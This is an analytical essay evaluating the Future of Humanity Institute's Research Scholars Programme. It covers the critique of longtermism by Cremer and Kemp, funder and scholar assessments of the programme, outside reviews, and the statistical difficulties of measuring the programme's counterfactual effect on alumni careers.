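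Strong longtermists often compare actions by expected value, multiplying how good an outcome would be by how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate of 10¹⁶ future people even if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone alive today. Cremer and Kemp worry that this reasoning could justify dangerous emergency measures and that governments could misuse it.

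Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The second figure is weak evidence because it describes only the association's members, not everyone who might agree with them, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. They also accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they think it is risky to rely on a single unusual view when nobody knows which one is right. They recommend studying extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, using better methods of risk assessment, involving a wider range of researchers, and giving the public a say through deliberation.

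A good reply to the charge of narrowness is that you don't have to be a utilitarian or a transhumanist to think that the future could contain far more of value than the present and that we have a duty to protect it. Those two claims may be enough to make existential risk a priority. Cremer and Kemp anticipate part of this reply by accepting that many moral theories give reasons to care about extinction. But they deny that these reasons establish strong longtermism, which says how much the far future should count against the needs of people alive now. The disagreement therefore matters most where the far future and present needs conflict. Many ways of preventing a pandemic would be worth paying for on either view.

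A commenter on Cremer's forum post about the paper's reception raised different objections. They thought the paper tried to cover too much and often made assertions instead of arguments, and they pointed out that it never dealt with how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. That last point seems right and serious. People who don't exist yet can't take part in a citizens' assembly, so a method that relies on the views of living people could neglect the future people longtermists worry about. But a small group of researchers and donors wouldn't necessarily represent them any better.

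According to the post, the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Some senior scholars warned them privately that they could lose their funding for criticising central figures, and some people tried to stop publication. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. In the replies, MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund critical work, and a commenter said that whoever had given such warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy. This is decent evidence that people were afraid of losing funding, but not that any funder punished anyone.

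Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, and still describe the techno-utopian approach as dominant. Cremer says that many people thanked the authors privately but would not have dared to write such a paper themselves. If some of them were former scholars, the public record makes the alumni look more united than they are, especially as so many of those who can be traced went on to work for funders or for organisations that rely on funders.

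## How the record has been used to judge the programme

There appears to be no published evaluation of the Research Scholars Programme based on its alumni's careers. Most judgements of the programme have been favourable, but most came from people who worked at FHI, funded the programme or were on it at the time. The few outsiders who judged it relied heavily on what those people had written.

### FHI and its main funder

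Sandberg writes that FHI's junior researchers "have gone on to great things." That group includes more than the research scholars, and he doesn't name any of its members or count how many did well. He had worked alongside them, so he knew them better than an outsider would but also had more reason to be kind.

Sandberg also estimates in his history that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired, having given them short contracts so that it could take a chance on them. Three of the ten scholars who left in 2020 took or continued in posts at FHI, the same share. A new post isn't quite the same as an extension, and ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign here that FHI rated its first scholars much above or below its other recruits.

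Open Philanthropy showed its judgement of the programme through its grants. It paid for future scholars in May 2020 and for FHI's early-career programmes again in 2021, after it had had time to see how the first cohort was getting on. It published only brief reasons. In 2020 it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that a committee's combined judgements had set the amount. In 2021 it repeated this almost word for word and added that the grant was part of its work to increase the number of people researching humanity's long-run future. On its page about the 2018 award, it explained what the money was for but did not discuss the case for and against a training programme.

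None of these pages mentions a scholar's later career. There was little to mention in May 2020, because the first cohort still had months left in the programme. FHI's staff reviewed all three pages before publication, so they are unlikely to contain much frank criticism. Open Philanthropy may have had much better evidence in private. According to MATS, Open Philanthropy has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and it could have done the same for FHI.

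Open Philanthropy later hired at least four former scholars, which is a more convincing endorsement than the grants because a funder can tolerate a few disappointing grants but has to work with its staff every day. The hires show that it thought well of those four, but not how much the programme contributed to their ability.

### What scholars thought in 2020

About 11 of the 19 scholars answered questions for *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, which the project manager published to help people decide whether to apply for the third round. The project manager left out some questions, lightly edited some answers and warned that the sample probably wasn't representative. Many of the scholars were still in their posts and were answering someone who helped to run the programme, so they were likely to be generous.

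One participant said joining was the best career decision they could have made at the time, because FHI gave them the money, contacts and institutional support to get established in a new field. Another thought the programme had helped them much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with their career or their impact on the world, which they found somewhat ironic.

The complaints are probably more informative, since the scholars had less reason to make them. Several found it hard to work with so little structure. One had expected to cope because they had written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision. But their supervisor had given them a theorem to prove, and they could always tell whether a proof worked. At FHI they could use any method from any discipline, and often couldn't tell whether they had found a good paper or were making progress at a reasonable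 pace. If scholars couldn't tell how well their research was going, a funder reading a summary of it would have struggled too.

Other complaints were about contact with people outside the Institute. One scholar gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in the previous two years, and concluded that you needed a strong drive to seek people out. A philosopher missed having senior colleagues to guide them in their subject. Both problems would matter most to someone who wanted an academic career. They may partly explain why none of the nine later scholars has a confirmed permanent academic post, though some may never have wanted one.

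In the replies, someone who had worked with several scholars predicted that in five years alumni would say they had valued the prestige of the post when applying for policy or academic jobs, the paid time to find out what work suited them, and the network. The project manager agreed that a lot of the value would only become obvious after the programme, and said its size was still quite uncertain. The best evidence at that point was the Future of Humanity Institute's list of first destinations. The five years ended in August 2025, but no follow-up survey of the alumni has appeared.

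### Outside evaluations

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (June 2021), Nuño Sempere examined what one would need to know to quantify the impact of each of twelve organisations. He had hoped to see whether such estimates could be used to compare the organisations, but he did not get as far as producing them. He put FHI in an appendix of evaluations he was less sure about, and wrote that the FHI evaluation arguably shouldn't exist because FHI was too large to assess in a short time.

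He mostly relied on FHI's status instead, which he called a lagging indicator. An institute's reputation depends on work it did years ago, so it can stay high after the work gets worse. It is even weaker evidence about one programme within the institute, especially one that was less than three years old.

Sempere guessed that the programme worked much like grants to individual researchers, but with the added benefit of prestige from the association with Oxford. That seems plausible, but the benefit goes to the scholar first. If Oxford's name helps a former scholar beat an equally good candidate to a job, the field is no better off. The field does gain if the name helps a scholar get a hearing, for instance with a government department, that nobody else in the field would have had.

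Sempere also remarked that the programme was large enough that it made sense to talk about the average quality of its researchers, but he did not try to estimate it. He referred readers to a "review" of the programme, but this was the project manager's collection of scholars' answers. He thanked Ozzie Gooen, a scholar from the first cohort, for comments on the post.

Donors could also consult a yearly review of AI safety organisations. The reviewer judged FHI mainly by its papers and did not discuss the programme in the 2018 and 2019 entries. In 2020 the reviewer thought the programme had worked well before the pandemic, but suspected that it had since become less effective because FHI relied more on informal contact than on formal management. The reviewer also linked to the same collection of answers, calling it a fairly good review. In 2021 FHI did not tell the reviewer who had joined or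 left.

Both outside assessments referred readers to the answers that about 11 scholars had given their own project manager. Treating the two assessments and the scholars' answers as three separate endorsements would therefore count much of the same evidence more than once.

The yearly reviews are more useful on the scholars' research, because the reviewer had read some of it. The reviewer called the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, which van Merwijk co-wrote, excellent, and also thought well of the guide to impact statements that Prunkl co-wrote, partly because it filled a gap before a standard guide existed. But the reviewer was not convinced by the new way of classifying AI policy problems that Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed, and had not yet seen any confusion that it would clear up. These are one reader's opinions of three co-written papers, but they suggest that scholars were producing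 work that an informed outsider thought worth reading.

### Would they have got there anyway?

A complete list of successful alumni would not show how much credit the programme deserves, because that depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A scholar who now works on AI policy might have entered the field without FHI, or the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. The programme has added someone to the field only if neither is true.

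The second possibility matters more for some careers than for others. A think tank hiring a research analyst usually has other candidates. But if Gooen had not founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, probably nobody else would have built the same software. Founders therefore seem more likely to have added something, though Gooen's funder could have spent the $200,000 on another project.

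The first possibility is harder to rule out because FHI took only about one applicant in twenty. Many of those it chose would probably have done well anyway, and in similar fields. One FHI member, whom Sandberg quotes, thought the Institute worked because of the right, rare people and a particular intellectual culture, not its organisational structure. If so, the scholars' good careers may owe a lot to how FHI selected them. Any benefit from the culture would still count in the programme's favour, since two years in it was the main thing FHI had to offer.

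Nearly half of the people FHI recruited were strangers to the selection committee, which is some evidence that the programme reached new people. If the committee had mostly chosen friends, the programme would have done little more than move insiders from one job to another.

But someone can be unknown to a few people in Oxford without being new to the field. The first-cohort scholar who knew none of the others well had already been to several effective altruism conferences. The research statement would have put off most people who had never thought about which projects are valuable for the world. The committee's figure is decent evidence that FHI looked beyond its own circle. Finding out whether it brought in people who would otherwise have done something else would require knowing the scholars' other plans, and no public source gives these for more than a few of them.

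Newer programmes have the same problem. In 2026 an outside evaluator audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, not including FHI's, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect had only asked participants about it.

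MATS, the research training programme where Binder and Righetti are mentors, was among the most open of the 17. When it surveyed its alumni, 78% of those who answered credited it with a publication that they would "possibly" or "probably" not have produced otherwise. However, fewer than half of the alumni replied, and "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods. In addition, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

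MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim to be the sole reason anyone gets hired. If a problem is urgent, it's worth having someone start on it a year earlier, and an evaluator who looked only at where people ended up would miss that benefit.

FHI's programme would be harder to defend in this way. Most of the audited programmes last less than six months, while FHI's lasted two years and was meant for people who had not yet settled on a topic. Some scholars may have become established sooner than they would have alone. But if the programme was worth its cost, this was probably because of the research they did during those two years or the better careers they chose afterwards.

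### A hypothetical comparison with near-miss applicants

A better way to estimate the programme's effect is to compare scholars with applicants whom FHI narrowly rejected. No selection process is precise enough to rank everyone correctly, so the last person admitted and the first person rejected are likely to be about equally able. If the two groups' careers then differ on average, the programme is a likely reason. Early judgements can be imprecise. Of 60 junior AI safety researchers rated by one senior researcher, the two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

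FHI had most of what such a study needs, including about 400 applications from the first two rounds. Applicants it interviewed but rejected would be a natural comparison group. It's unclear whether anyone still has the records now that FHI has closed, and a researcher would need the applicants' consent or some other legal basis to use them.

If someone identified the 19 applicants who came closest to being selected, they could be compared with the 19 scholars. In a made-up example where 15 of the scholars and 11 of the applicants now work in FHI's fields, the shares would be 79% and 58%. That gap of 21 percentage points sounds like a clear success.

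With so few people, however, much of that gap could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 19 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 19) ≈ 0.147,

or about 15 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from roughly −8 to 50 points. The results would be compatible with a programme that made an enormous difference, and also with one that made people slightly less likely to stay in the field.

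A larger sample would narrow the interval, but FHI's programme was too small to provide one. If the two shares stayed the same, each group would need about 36 people for the interval to exclude zero, and FHI probably had no more than 27 scholars. A researcher could instead keep the 19 scholars and add more rejected applicants, but would need about 90 of them. That is nearly a quarter of all unsuccessful applicants in the first two rounds, and many of them would not have been near misses. The 2026 audit recommends pooling results from several programmes for this reason.

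People who turned down an offer from FHI are another possible comparison group. They had passed the same selection as the scholars, but they presumably had better options, and there were too few of them to tell us much.

A near-miss comparison also measures the programme's effect on the weakest scholars it admitted, which is a poor guide to what FHI achieved if one or two people in a cohort do most of the good. But the strongest applicants were the most likely to succeed without FHI, so the programme may have made less difference to them than their careers suggest.

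Counting who stayed in the field also doesn't measure whether scholars learned to choose their actions well, which was the skill the Future of Humanity Institute wanted to teach. A scholar who left because they had good reasons to think they could do more good elsewhere would count as a failure.

FHI could have tested scholars' judgement more directly. Applicants already did a few hours of analysis as a trial task. Two years later, FHI could have given scholars and near-miss applicants a similar task and had someone mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The groups would still have been small, but the test would have measured judgement instead of job titles. There is no public record of FHI trying anything like it.
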